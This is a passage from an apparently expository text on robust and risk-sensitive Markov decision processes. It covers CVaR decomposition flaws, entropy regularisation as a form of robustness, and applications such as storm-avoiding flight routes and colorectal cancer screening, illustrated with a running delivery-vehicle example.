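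The step-by-step score can also be higher than the whole-return score. Suppose a coin toss gives the driver either a routine parcel worth 5 or a fragile one, which breaks and is worth 0 with probability 0.25 and is worth 10 otherwise. At α = 0.5, the fragile parcel scores 5, the same as the routine one, so the step-by-step score is 5. The worst half of the final outcomes consists of breakages, with a total probability of 0.125, and routine deliveries, with 0.375, so the whole-return score is 3.75. A designer therefore can't assume that using the same α at every step is more cautious than applying it to the whole return.

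Shapiro proves that, in general, the step-by-step score is a lower bound on the whole-return score if the step-by-step adversary can use every conditional distribution that appears anywhere in the whole-return set. That set includes distributions under which a fragile parcel is rare but always breaks, so the step-by-step adversary could make the parcel certain to be fragile and certain to break. The score would then be 0, which is a valid bound but far too low. Shapiro also finds that the two versions agree for every objective only for exceptional whole-horizon sets.

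### The flaw in CVaR decompositions

The CVaR of the total cost also has a robust interpretation. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) showed in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that it equals the expected cost under the worst modelling errors within a budget. Along any path, the adversary may multiply the nominal transition probabilities by ratios whose product never exceeds 1/α. This limit links the adversary's choices at different states, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular.

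Tracking the adversary's remaining budget, by adding the current risk level to the state, might restore a Bellman equation. Suppose α = 0.5 and the adversary doubles the blockage probability on the first fast trip. If the road is blocked, the adversary has used its whole budget and must follow the nominal model afterwards, so the level becomes 1. If the road is clear, the adversary has multiplied the probability of that outcome by 0.8/0.9. It may then multiply later probabilities by up to 2.25, so the level becomes 0.44. Chow and colleagues proposed a dynamic program over states and risk levels, and several later algorithms adopted it, including some for planning the motion of automated vehicles.

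This calculation is correct for a fixed policy but can fail when the planner uses it to choose one, as Hau, Delage and colleagues showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023). Their counterexample has one decision and α = 0.5. The process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In state 1, a gamble gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, while a safe action gives 0.

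With the gamble, the worst half of the outcomes averages −14. With the safe action it averages 0, so 0 is the best achievable CVaR. The decomposition reports 4. To see why, let ζ be the probability that the adversary gives to state 1. Then:

- the safe action is worth 10 − 10ζ;
- the gamble is worth the larger of 10 − 60ζ and 90ζ − 50.

A policy must choose an action before the adversary chooses ζ. The safe action's worst value is then 0, at ζ = 1, and the gamble's is −14, at ζ = 0.4. The decomposition reverses the order and lets the planner pick the better action for each ζ. The better action's value is lowest at ζ = 0.6, where the two actions tie at 4. If the planner breaks the tie in favour of the gamble, its policy has a true CVaR of −14, but the value function gives 4. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help, because the error comes from swapping the maximum and the minimum.

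*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the problem to the same kind of mismatch, which it calls the CVaR evaluation gap. This gap is the difference between the value function of a policy that reacts to the running risk level and the CVaR that the policy actually achieves. In the counterexample, the value function is computed as if the planner could take different actions at different risk levels in state 1, but only one level occurs there when the policy runs.

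Hau and colleagues also found that a published decomposition for EVaR was wrong even for a fixed policy. Their corrected version still fails when used to choose a policy. A similar method does work for percentiles, because dividing the risk level among the states is then a maximisation, like choosing an action, and the two steps can be done in either order.

An older method for whole-return CVaR remains valid. It uses the formula

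CVaR = max over z of { z − (1/α) · E[max(z − R, 0)] }

where R is the total return and z acts as a target. For a fixed z, minimising the expected shortfall below the target is an ordinary MDP, provided the state includes the reward collected so far. The planner solves this problem for many values of z and keeps the best. Choosing the policy and choosing z are both maximisations, so there is no gap.

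The right decision depends on the reward so far. Suppose one delivery remains. If the firm needs 8 more to reach the target, the safe route gets it there for certain. If it needs 10, the safe route always leaves it 2 short, while the fast route leaves it 1 short on average, so it should take the fast route. The drawback of including accumulated reward in the state is that it can take many values, which makes the state space large. This is why researchers found the bounded risk level attractive.

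### Penalised adversaries

The entropic formula replaces a limit on the adversary with a price. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed this idea for decision makers who distrust their own model, under the name multiplier preferences. In an MDP with a penalty at every step, the Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of −(1/β) · ln Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · exp(−β[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)])

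The penalised equation is easier to solve than the equation for a KL set, which requires a search for the best dual variable for every state-action pair, because the penalty fixes that variable at 1/β. Cheng Tang and coauthors apply divergence penalties to offline reinforcement learning, with a separate penalty for each factor in a d-rectangular model. Some papers call penalised problems soft-robust MDPs, a name that Lobo and colleagues use for a different objective.

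The equation above discounts the penalties along with the rewards. To get the entropic risk of the total discounted return instead, a planner must replace β with βγ^t at step t. It then becomes less risk-averse over time, and its policy may depend on t.

Penalising KL divergence and limiting it also have different effects as the stakes change. A KL set of fixed radius allows the same rise in the blockage probability whether a clear road is worth 1, 10 or 100. With a fixed β of 0.151, the adversary raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.11, 0.33 and almost 1, respectively. A fixed β can be useful because it concentrates caution on the decisions that matter most. But β depends on the units of reward, and a designer who switches from euros to cents without dividing β by 100 will get a different policy.

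The true mean can fall below the penalised value. The fast route scores 8 at β = 0.151, yet its mean is 6.65 if the true blockage probability is one third. The score still guarantees a mean of at least 8 − KL(p, p̂)/β under any true distribution p, a bound that weakens as p moves away from p̂. For a blockage probability of 0.2, the bound is 7.7 and the actual mean is 8. This kind of guarantee suits a designer who can't specify the limits of the plausible set, while a hard set is better for someone who has to promise a specific minimum over a specific range.

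Hansen and Sargent recommend judging the size of the penalty by how easily one could distinguish the adversary's model from the nominal one using the available data. With 2 blockages in 20 recorded trips, β = 0.151 looks excessive as protection against model error. If the true blockage probability were one third, 20 trips would include two or fewer blockages less than 2% of the time.

### Choosing a risk level and a model set

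The risk level should reflect how a bad outcome would affect whoever bears it. This level matters most for one-time decisions, such as a rescue mission, or for a firm that a single large loss could bankrupt. The choice of model set should instead be based on evidence, including the number of records, the simulator's known faults and the changes expected after training. The model set matters even to someone indifferent to risk, because a wrong model lowers the average result.

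Using one parameter to represent both ignorance and risk aversion causes problems as data accumulate. Suppose the firm has 20 trips on record and accounts for its ignorance by setting the CVaR level to 0.31, which raises the blockage probability from 0.1 to the confidence limit of 0.32. After 10,000 trips, the firm knows that the probability is close to 0.1, but the CVaR level is still 0.31 and the planner still rejects the fast route. If the firm instead represents its aversion to lost deliveries with a radius that shrinks as data accumulate, the planner eventually becomes risk-neutral even though the firm's preferences haven't changed.

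A single parameter can also hide the combined effect. With 10 blockages in 100 trips, the highest plausible blockage probability is about 0.18, which gives the fast route a worst-case mean of 8.2. With a known probability of 0.1 and a mild CVaR level of 0.8, the fast route scores 8.75. Both figures exceed the safe route's 8, so either test alone favours the fast route. But a firm that is both unsure of the probability and averse to losses should apply CVaR under the worst plausible model. The fast route then scores 10(1 − 0.18/0.8), or about 7.8, which makes the safe route the better choice.

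CVaR and entropic risk cannot protect against events missing from the nominal model at any risk level because, like KL sets, they only reweight outcomes that already have positive probability. *Robustness to Modeling Errors in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Problems* (Shao, Gupta and Haskell, 2022) accordingly studies model errors as a separate question for planners who are already risk-averse.

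## The link to entropy-regularised methods

The adversary in the previous section incurs a penalty for moving away from the nominal kernel. Entropy regularisation adds a similar term to the policy's objective, a bonus for choosing actions more randomly. Several standard algorithms, including SAC, already use this bonus, and their policies often perform well when conditions change. If adding the bonus were equivalent to solving a robust MDP, developers would get robustness without designing an uncertainty set or training an adversary.

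### The softmax policy

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximises the expected sum of

r(s, a) + α · H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(a) · log π(a)

and π(a) is the probability of taking action a in the current state. The entropy H(π) is 0 for a policy that always takes the same action and log A for one that chooses equally among A actions. The temperature α sets the weight of the bonus. If Q(s, a) is the value of an action, including all later bonuses, the best policy and its value are

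π(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/α) and V(s) = α · log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/α)

This is the softmax policy. The delivery vehicle's fast route has a value of 9 and its safe route a value of 8, so at a temperature of 1 the policy chooses the fast route with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. The mean value is 8.73, and the entropy bonus of 0.58 brings the total to 9.31. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) observe in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that such a policy is most random where several actions are about equally good, and that it gives every action a nonzero probability.

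### A worst case over rewards

Randomness protects a player whose opponent can exploit a predictable choice, as in rock-paper-scissors. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) make this intuition exact in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*. They show that, for any convex penalty on the policy, maximising the regularised objective is equivalent to playing against an adversary who replaces the reward r with another reward r′ and is penalised for the change.

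As with the coherent risk measures, duality turns the concave objective into a minimum of linear functions. Each function is linear in how often the policy visits each state-action pair, so it equals an expected reward plus a constant. The regularised objective is therefore a minimum over reward functions, and a minimax theorem allows the maximisation over policies and the adversary's minimisation over reward functions to be done in either order.

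For entropy in a single state, the inequality behind the result is

Σ π(a) · r′(a) + α · log[ (1/A) · Σ exp((r(a) − r′(a))/α) ] ≥ Σ π(a) · r(a) + α · (H(π) − log A)

with equality at r′(a) = r(a) − α · log(A · π(a)). The constant log A doesn't affect which policy is best. One can replace the adversary's price with a limit, so that it may choose any r′ for which the average of exp((r − r′)/α) over actions is at most exp(ε/α). Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write the set in this form. Raising the budget ε lowers every policy's worst case by ε, so the softmax policy stays optimal.

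With ε = 0 and α = 1, the delivery firm's adversary may choose any values f and s for the two routes that satisfy

exp(9 − f) + exp(8 − s) ≤ 2

Against the softmax policy, the adversary lowers the fast route's reward by 0.38 and raises the safe route's by 0.62, so that both are worth 8.62. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) describes how the adversary balances reward decreases with increases in each state. If the safe route stays at 8, the fast route can't fall below 9. A larger budget would let the fast route fall, but it would also allow an equal reduction on the safe route.

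Husain and colleagues also prove that the regularised policy is optimal for the reward the adversary picks. This result is weaker than it appears because, under their conditions for entropy, that reward has the form V(s) − γ · (expected V at the next state), which makes all actions in a state equally good. Every policy is then optimal for it, just as every mixture of the two routes earns 8.62.

Husain and colleagues trained SAC on a distorted reward and tested it on the true one over 1,000 episodes. On a pendulum task, they added about 5 to every reward of −5 or less, which made bad positions look better than they were. Some entropy improved the true return, but an entropy weight of 1 reduced performance. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, moderate weights again did better than no entropy, while a weight of 2.5 was too high.

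### A lower bound for changed transitions

Robust MDPs are mainly about transitions, and here the link is looser. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, give a lower bound on the return under altered transitions. They assume episodes of T steps, positive rewards, transition distributions with finite entropy and a temperature of 1. To get the bound for a reward r, a developer has to train on a different, pessimistic reward:

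r̄(s, a) = (1/T) · log r(s, a) + entropy of P̂(· | s, a)

The logarithm gives extra weight to low rewards. The second term favours actions with random outcomes, where an adversary has less to exploit. If the transitions are equally random everywhere, this term is constant and the developer can drop it. Otherwise, computing it requires a good model of the transitions.

The set contains every kernel P for which the following sum over the steps of an episode, averaged over the nominal paths of the policy, is at most ε:

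log Σ P̂(s′ | s, a′) / P(s′ | s, a′)

where the inner sum runs over all actions a′ and next states s′. The derivation has three steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the policy's return under P, and rewrite that return as an average over nominal paths, each weighted by how much more or less likely P makes it.
2. Use the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. This leaves the average log reward minus a term log(P̂/P) for every transition.
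3. Treat log(P̂/P) as a cut in reward. The duality between entropy and altered rewards then limits the total damage.

Writing J for the maximum-entropy objective with the pessimistic reward, the result is

return under any P in the set ≥ T · exp(J − ε)

The printed theorem leaves out the −ε term, and without it the bound can fail. Suppose a one-step task has deterministic transitions and two actions that both earn 1. The uniform policy has J = log 2, so the printed formula gives a lower bound of 2. But the policy earns only 1, or 1.69 with the entropy bonus that the theorem includes. Ashlag and colleagues subtract the budget, ε, in a similar bound. For a fixed budget, the omission doesn't change which policy maximises the bound.

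Unlike the KL sets in the earlier sections, this set excludes any kernel that gives zero probability to a nominally possible transition, but allows transitions that are impossible under the nominal model. It is also not centred on the nominal model. On the fast route, the sum of ratios is 0.9/0.9 + 0.1/0.1 = 2 for the nominal model and 0.9/0.5 + 0.1/0.5 = 2 for a blockage probability of 0.5. Any budget large enough to include the nominal model therefore includes a model in which half of all trips on that route are blocked.

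Even so, the theorem gives no useful result for the delivery example, because a blocked road has a reward of 0 and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Adding a constant to all rewards would fix this, but it would also change the policy, since the logarithm compresses large rewards more than small ones.

In Eysenbach and Levine's example, the next state is a linear function of the state and action plus Gaussian noise. The adversary can shift the mean by an amount that grows with the square root of the budget, but it must also increase the noise, because the penalty is infinite if the noise stays the same. The set therefore excludes a shift in the mean alone, such as a steady crosswind without extra turbulence.

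### What a higher temperature does

Eysenbach and Levine show that the budget in their theorem is at least the policy's total expected entropy, and conclude that a larger entropy coefficient gives a larger uncertainty set. Yet in their appendix they find that the set of altered rewards shrinks as the coefficient rises, while Ashlag and colleagues find that it grows.

The disagreement comes from the constant α · log A. The appendix requires the sum of exp((r − r′)/α) over actions to be at most 1. For the delivery firm, f must then be above 9 and s above 8, so the set contains only improvements on the original rewards. At a higher temperature the improvements must be larger, which shrinks the set. Ashlag and colleagues apply this limit to the average instead of the sum. The original rewards then belong to the set, and a higher temperature lets the adversary cut some rewards further in exchange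 for raising others.

A developer therefore has to check how a paper normalises the uncertainty set before interpreting the temperature as its radius. The temperature also depends on the units of reward, as the entropic risk parameter β does.

### Eysenbach and Levine's experiments

The clearest results come from tasks with several workable routes. In one, a simulated arm pushes a puck to a goal. After training, the researchers added a barrier of three 3 cm blocks. They used the same code for both methods, with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 for maximum-entropy training and 0.00001 for ordinary training. Over 100 test episodes, the ordinary policy almost always hit the barrier, while the maximum-entropy policy often went round it. In another test, they displaced the puck after 20 steps, and only the policy with the largest coefficient was robust to the larger displacements.

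In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the most damaging position of the hole. Both methods succeeded nearly 100% of the time when the hole moved only slightly. At 1.5 and 2 cm only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, and beyond that neither did.

They also compared maximum-entropy training with two action-robust methods on simulated robots whose mass changed after training, using five training runs and 30 test episodes per policy. Maximum-entropy training with a large entropy coefficient was at least competitive. Because the action-robust methods used an older base algorithm, the researchers gave them larger networks, a second value network or more exploration. These changes made little difference overall, although one action-robust method with a larger network became the best method on the Hopper robot at high masses.

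A further test used ten small problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions. The researchers looked for a reward whose entropy set contained all five possibilities, then trained on it. On average, the resulting policies earned 91% of the best achievable worst-case reward. Choosing actions at random earned 60%, and optimising the lowest reward for each action earned 56%. This suggests the duality is useful when a developer can list the possible rewards and design the training reward around them.

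Their test on four standard control tasks is less informative. The adversarial reward was r − log π(a), whose average is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy. Maximum-entropy training optimises almost exactly that quantity, so it was almost certain to beat ordinary training. As described, none of the transition tests used the pessimistic reward, so they support entropy as a practical technique but do not test the bound.

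### The missing information about risk

If the fast route's success rate in the delivery example falls from 0.9 to 0.5, its value drops from 9 to 5, while the safe route's value stays at 8.

| Policy | Share of trips on the fast route | Value at a success rate of 0.9 | Value at a success rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 100% | 9 | 5 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 88% | 8.9 | 5.4 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 73% | 8.7 | 5.8 |
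| Softmax, temperature 5 | 55% | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| Uniform | 50% | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Always safe | 0% | 8 | 8 |

At temperature 1, the policy earns about 5.8, a little more than always taking the fast route and far less than always taking the safe one. It never earns more than 6.5 at any positive temperature. A robust planner whose set includes success rates from 0.5 to 0.9 would take the safe route and guarantee 8.

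The softmax formula uses only the nominal values 9 and 8, so it gives the same policy whether the fast route, the safe route or neither is uncertain. Raising the temperature spreads the risk over both routes, but can't direct the vehicle towards the reliable one.

Ashlag and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If a regulariser depends only on the policy and the nominal kernel, and is not always zero, no set of transition kernels makes the worst-case return equal the nominal return plus that regulariser for every reward. This is because transitions don't affect the return when every step earns a reward of 1, so the worst case equals the nominal return and the regulariser would have to be zero. Entropy doesn't meet this requirement, because it is positive for a random policy.

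### Regularisers that use the value function

By the same argument, a regulariser for transition uncertainty must depend on the values of the next states, so that it disappears when those values are all equal. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) derive such a term in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, and Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) extend the theory in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*.

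For an s-rectangular set with Euclidean distance, the calculation is short. Let the adversary change the rewards in a state by amounts whose squares sum to at most σ². It can lower the expected reward by at most

σ · √(Σ π(a)²)

The square root is 1 for a policy that always takes one action and 1/√A for a uniform one. Reward uncertainty therefore acts as a regulariser that favours randomness, though its formula differs from entropy. Now let the adversary change the transition probabilities by amounts whose squares sum to at most ρ², with each row still adding up to 1. As long as no probability becomes negative, it can lower the value by at most

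γρ · √(Σ π(a)²) · √(Σ (V(s′) − V̄)²)

where V̄ is the plain average of V over the possible next states. The last factor measures how much it matters where the process goes. Derman and colleagues call an MDP with both terms twice regularised, and prove that its value function equals the robust value function.

This second term can also reflect which action is risky. With an sa-rectangular set, each action has its own radius, so the planner subtracts a separate penalty from each action's value. The fast route's two outcomes are worth 10 and 0, which makes the last factor √50 = 7.07 and the route's value 9 − 7.07ρ. If the firm gives the safe route a radius of 0, it switches to that route once ρ exceeds 0.14. At that radius the adversary can raise the blockage probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the same break-even point as before.

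Because the penalty has a formula, the planner doesn't have to solve a minimisation at every update. Derman and colleagues show that policy iteration then takes about as long as in an ordinary regularised MDP. They also give a Q-learning version that converges, and a version for neural networks that estimates the value term from data. These methods reduce computation, but they still solve robust MDPs with an explicit radius, so the developer has to decide how large the transition errors could be.

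### Entropy on top of an uncertainty set

A developer can also keep the uncertainty set and use entropy as well. Mai and Jaillet (2021), in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, apply the softmax to worst-case action values. For an sa-rectangular set,

V(s) = α · log Σ exp(h(s, a)/α), where h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Repeated updates converge to a single solution, as they do for the ordinary robust Bellman equation. The policy is a softmax over h. For success rates between 0.5 and 0.9, the worst-case value is 5 for the fast route and 8 for the other route. At temperature 1, the vehicle takes the fast route on 4.7% of trips. Its policy earns 7.86 in the worst case and 8.05 under the nominal model.

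With a convex s-rectangular set, the adversary needs one transition table for all the actions. Mai and Jaillet swap the maximum and the minimum, which is valid here. The adversary then minimises the sum of the exponentials, a convex problem solvable in polynomial time, though apparently not with the fast bisection available for sa-rectangular KL sets. Their main application is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an expert's reward from the expert's behaviour. An expert who avoids an outcome because the transitions leading to it are uncertain may seem to dislike the outcome itself.

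### Newer evidence

Many implementations train the random policy but deploy only its most likely action. In the delivery example that action is the fast route, so all the protection that randomness provided is lost. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) nevertheless finds a benefit from this kind of training in longer tasks. The researchers trained policies for a pendulum and the Hopper robot without noise, then tested each policy's most likely actions under random disturbances over 100 episodes. Higher training temperatures made the policies more robust but lowered their return.

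This happens because Q includes future entropy bonuses. Suppose a ledge is worth 10 but leaves a robot only one acceptable next action, while a wide path is worth 9.5 and leaves four equally good ones. At temperature 1, the next step's bonus adds log 4, or about 1.4, to the wide path, so the robot prefers that path even when it acts without randomness. This helps against action noise because a disturbed action is more likely to still be acceptable on the wide path.

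However, the bonus depends on how the designer divides up the actions. If the delivery firm lists two lanes of the safe route as separate actions, the share of fast trips at temperature 1 falls from 73% to 58%, even though the risk has not changed.

Ashlag and colleagues study a different bonus, for the entropy of the distribution of visited states. Policy entropy tends to add noise around one good path, whereas state entropy rewards using several paths. In their experiments, the state-entropy bonus improved performance when an obstacle blocked part of the environment, without making the policy worse under small, uniform changes. The gains shrank when they estimated the state distribution from few trial runs. They also prove a lower bound for changed transitions, but don't claim that it is tight.

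Some of the robustness may come from the way entropy affects optimisation. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) trained PPO policies to control two chaotic systems, Lorenz and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky. They used five entropy levels with ten training runs each, and reduced the entropy bonus to zero over the first quarter of training. They then added noise to the policies' observations.

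On the Lorenz system, raising the initial entropy kept reducing the damage from noise. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, it helped only up to a threshold, and the highest level made the policies less robust again. The more robust policies also tended to have smaller network weights and action probabilities that were less sensitive to changes in those weights. The researchers connect this to flat minima, solutions where small changes in the network's parameters barely affect performance.

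All the policies had the same objective for the last three quarters of training, so the worst-case-reward argument can't directly explain the differences between them. An effect on where training ends up is more plausible, but the evidence is a correlation on two systems. The tests also used observation noise, which a robust MDP of this kind doesn't cover.

### When entropy is enough

An entropy bonus needs only one parameter, works in widely used algorithms and requires no second network or search for the worst kernel. This simplicity matters because robust training can do worse than ordinary training, as it often did with a fixed KL radius in the experiments by Satheesh and colleagues. A developer should therefore try a well-tuned entropy bonus before building an adversary, especially for tasks with many good routes and disruptions that block only some of them.

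An explicit set is worth the extra work when the developer knows something about the error, such as which route has few records or how far friction could vary. An entropy bonus can't incorporate that information. The temperature also doesn't fall as records accumulate unless the developer lowers it, and the developer can't derive its value from a standard confidence level. An entropy bonus alone can't replace a robust value for an organisation that has to promise a minimum return under specified changes.

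A developer who has already trained a policy with entropy regularisation can still test the version that will be deployed against a few altered transition models.

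## Use in real systems

Researchers have applied robust planning to flight routes, cancer screening, intensive care and robots. Most of these studies end with a simulation or an analysis of historical data. A few physical robots have run the resulting policies, but none of the studies in this section put a robust policy into routine use.

### Aircraft routes around storms

Weather caused about 80% of air traffic delay in the United States in June 2000 and June 2001, according to Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong in *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*. Airlines and controllers treated any zone with a forecast storm as closed and sent flights around it. The forecasts missed 72% of storms and had a false alarm rate of 75%, and many flights detoured around clear sky as a result.

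Nilim and colleagues instead let the aircraft change its route after each weather update, every 15 minutes. In their test case, a 45-minute flight covers 360 nautical miles, and a storm zone 384 miles wide lies across the direct route. Under the nominal model, a storm lasts another 15 minutes with probability 0.80, and one forms in a clear zone with probability 0.25. The uncertainty set contains the storm probabilities under which 100 past transitions from each condition are sufficiently likely, so it is a reversed KL set. The counts appear to be illustrative, since they are round numbers.

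A storm can only lengthen the flight, so the adversary raises both probabilities in every state, without the trade-off in the crate example.

Always avoiding the zone adds 51.5% to the flight time. The ordinary optimal policy adds 8% if its probabilities are exactly right, but at least 25.1% if they are uncertain. The robust policy's delay is almost 10% lower than that, which apparently means percentage points of flight time. Computing the robust policy took 8.3 seconds, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary one.

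All of these results come from simulation, and the paper doesn't give the size of the set used in the last comparison. Under its formula, a 95% confidence set allows a storm to persist with probability up to about 0.88 and to form in a clear zone with probability up to about 0.36. The published curves also cover much larger sets, which allow a storm to form in a clear zone with probability above 0.9.

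### Medical decisions

Goh, Bayati and colleagues, in *Data Uncertainty in Markov Chains*, compared two ways of screening for colorectal cancer, an annual stool test and a colonoscopy every ten years. Their nominal model follows people from age 50 through stages such as small polyps, large polyps and cancer. With each person's screening history included, it has more than 15,000 states. The uncertainty set consists of intervals, mostly from published 95% confidence limits. The study computes the best and worst results of each fixed strategy rather than optimising a policy, and it discounts future years and costs at 3%.

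| Strategy | Life expectancy from age 50 (discounted years) | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 19.069 | $2,975 |
| Colonoscopy | 19.140 to 19.145 | $3,833 to $3,926 |
| Stool test | 19.142 to 19.153 | $2,043 to $2,621 |

The stool test costs less than colonoscopy even if every uncertain probability takes its least favourable value. The ranges for life expectancy overlap, so the analysis can't show which strategy leads to longer lives.

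The set is narrower than the range of estimates behind it. The stool test's chance of detecting a large polyp has four estimates: 67%, 37%, 36% and 20%. Goh and colleagues weight the sources equally, which amounts to averaging the ends of the four confidence intervals. The resulting range, 29% to 51%, excludes both the highest and the lowest estimate. The set would have to run from 17% to 76% to allow for any one of the studies being right.

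Julien Grand-Clément and coauthors studied when to move a deteriorating patient from a hospital ward to intensive care, using records from 21 hospitals. Their nominal model describes how a patient's severity score changes, and a few shared factors drive the uncertainty, as in an r-rectangular set. Under fairly general assumptions, the ordinary and robust policies both transfer every patient above some severity level. That level is lower for the robust policy, so it transfers more patients early. In simulations of the policies based on the records, small changes in the parameters noticeably affected mortality and length of stay.

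In a crowded unit, an early transfer that protects one patient can take a bed from another. The worst case for one patient may therefore not be the worst case for the ward, so the hospital has to check the robust policy against the full range of patient arrivals.

### Inventory, robots and language models

Inventory control is a natural application because demand often changes. However, Lu et al. and Li et al. used constructed inventory problems, and neither group tested a policy in a working shop.

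Robots provide the clearest hardware results. In 2017 Lerrel Pinto and coauthors trained a robot arm to grasp objects while an adversary tried to shake or snatch them loose. The arm picked up 82% of new objects, compared with 68% when trained without an adversary. In 2024 Junfeng Long and coauthors trained a four-legged robot in simulation against a network that chose when and how to push it, whereas earlier methods usually drew the pushes at random. The team then ran the policy on a real robot, which walked on its hind legs in one task.

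The hardware tests suggest that policies trained adversarially in simulation can also work on real systems, but neither test establishes a guaranteed minimum return for a stated set of transition kernels.

Language-model agents are harder to fit into this framework because the next state may be a web page or a user's reply, and nobody can list the possible texts with nominal probabilities. Related work has therefore modelled uncertainty in other parts of the problem. In 2025 Debmalya Mandal and coauthors developed training methods for language models that allow for a change in the mix of prompts, which is a change in the starting state. They trained on one collection of human preferences and tested on two other datasets, where the robust versions did better on average. The methods don't cover a tool or website that starts responding differently halfway through a task.

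### A procedure for practitioners

A planner can begin by listing the ways the real transitions might differ from the model and noting which transitions each one affects. For the aircraft, these include sampling error in the storm counts, a biased forecast, an unusually stormy season and a storm that moves. The planner should also note which errors share a cause, since this determines whether a rectangular set is reasonable.

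The next step is to choose the uncertainty set, whose shape should depend on the kind of error, as discussed earlier. For sampling error, Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* suggests setting the size by resampling the data or by a large-sample approximation. They derive the confidence level for a fixed transition kernel, then let the adversary change the kernel over time because that problem is easier to solve. The resulting policy is safe for a fixed kernel but may be more cautious than necessary. If the system is expected to change, the size has to come from past changes or expert judgement. According to Suilen and colleagues, general software for robust MDPs is still limited, though the model checkers PRISM and Storm both support basic interval models.

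The planner should then solve the problem for several radii and plot the nominal and worst-case return of each policy. In a simplified version of the flight problem, for example, the zone is clear at departure, the crew learns after 15 minutes whether a storm has formed, and the weather then stays the same. The only decision is how far to turn away from the direct route at the start. The table gives expected delays as a share of the direct flight time.

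| Highest storm probability in the set | Robust turn | Its delay at the nominal 25% | Its worst-case delay | Worst-case delay of the ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12° | 15.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 36% (95% confidence) | 19° | 15.8% | 21.6% | 21.9% |
| 60% | 34° | 18.4% | 32.9% | 35.8% |
| 100% | 50° | 23.8% | 47.1% | 58.9% |

At the 95% level, robustness changes the delay by only about 0.3 percentage points in either case, or a few seconds on this flight, so sampling error is a weak reason to turn further. A larger turn is justified only if the forecast could be badly wrong. In this reduced problem, a gap of about ten points, like the one Nilim and colleagues report, appears only when the worst-case storm is nearly certain.

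The planner should show the worst-case kernel to someone who knows the system. For example, a meteorologist can judge whether a 0.6 probability of a storm forming in a clear zone within 15 minutes is plausible. If the kernel is implausible, the planner should change the shape of the uncertainty set before reducing its radius, because a smaller set of the wrong shape may still contain impossible combinations and exclude likely ones.

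Tests should include changes that the set of transition models does not cover. Nilim and colleagues assume that storms neither move nor grow, so a useful test would let the storm zone drift or widen after take-off. The planner should also test the existing practice and a well-tuned ordinary policy in the same way, and should hold back some of the changes until after choosing the set's radius.

After deployment, the operator can compare observed transitions with the set. Suppose the set allows a storm to form with probability up to 0.36, and an alarm sounds if storms follow 12 or more of 20 clear intervals. The alarm would sound by mistake at most 2.5% of the time. If the true probability were 0.6, it would sound about 60% of the time. Each check requires 20 intervals, or five hours of observations while the zone is clear. The operator also needs a plan for responding to an alarm, such as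 returning to the old practice of avoiding the zone.

### What the guarantee leaves out

An uncertainty set covers errors in transitions, so it can't correct a badly chosen objective. Goh and colleagues also compare the strategies by total cost per expected year of life, which is $122 for the stool test and $202 for colonoscopy under the nominal model. Dividing the figures in the table gives about $156 for no screening, so by this measure no screening looks better than colonoscopy, even though people live longer with colonoscopy. The ratio counts every year of life as a benefit of the strategy, but people would have lived most of those years anyway. Comparing the extra cost with the extra years of life would be more informative.

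The screening model initially assumes that repeated stool tests are independent, so a polyp missed one year has the usual chance of detection the next. But some polyps may be undetectable by this test because of their position or chemistry, and the model has no state variable for this. Their probability of detection would be 0 every year, far below 29%, the lowest value in the set for large polyps. Confidence intervals for average accuracy don't reveal this problem.

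Goh and colleagues address this by varying the share of undetectable polyps and cancers. Even if every test after a first missed detection also failed, the stool test would cost at most about $172 per expected year of life, against at least $200 for colonoscopy. They then widen the intervals so that all of the parameters, up to 30,000, lie inside them with at least 95% probability. With these intervals, the stool test's advantage is certain only if the undetectable share is no more than about 0.7. The one study they found on this share suggests about 0.74 for large polyps.

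**Corrupted observations.** *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, distinguishes methods that protect against changed transitions, outside forces, altered actions and distorted observations. A policy trained against one of these has no automatic guarantee against the others. The flight model, for example, assumes that the pilot knows for certain whether there is a storm in any zone within 15 minutes' flying time. If the radar misses a storm, the aircraft may follow the clear-weather policy into it, and the computed worst-case delay no longer applies.

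Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem build their confidence region from an observed history of the decision process, so their guarantee applies only if the policy faces that same process. If the process changes and its true transition kernel lies outside the set, the simulation lemma still limits how far the policy's true value can fall below its robust value. That limit is loose for long tasks, so even a change slightly larger than the set's radius can matter.

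### Planning when the state is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes a decision maker who can't see the state directly. A doctor, for example, sees test results that may be false positives or negatives. If the probabilities are known, the doctor can summarise everything learned so far in a belief, a probability for each possible state. Two patients with different histories but the same belief need the same treatment.

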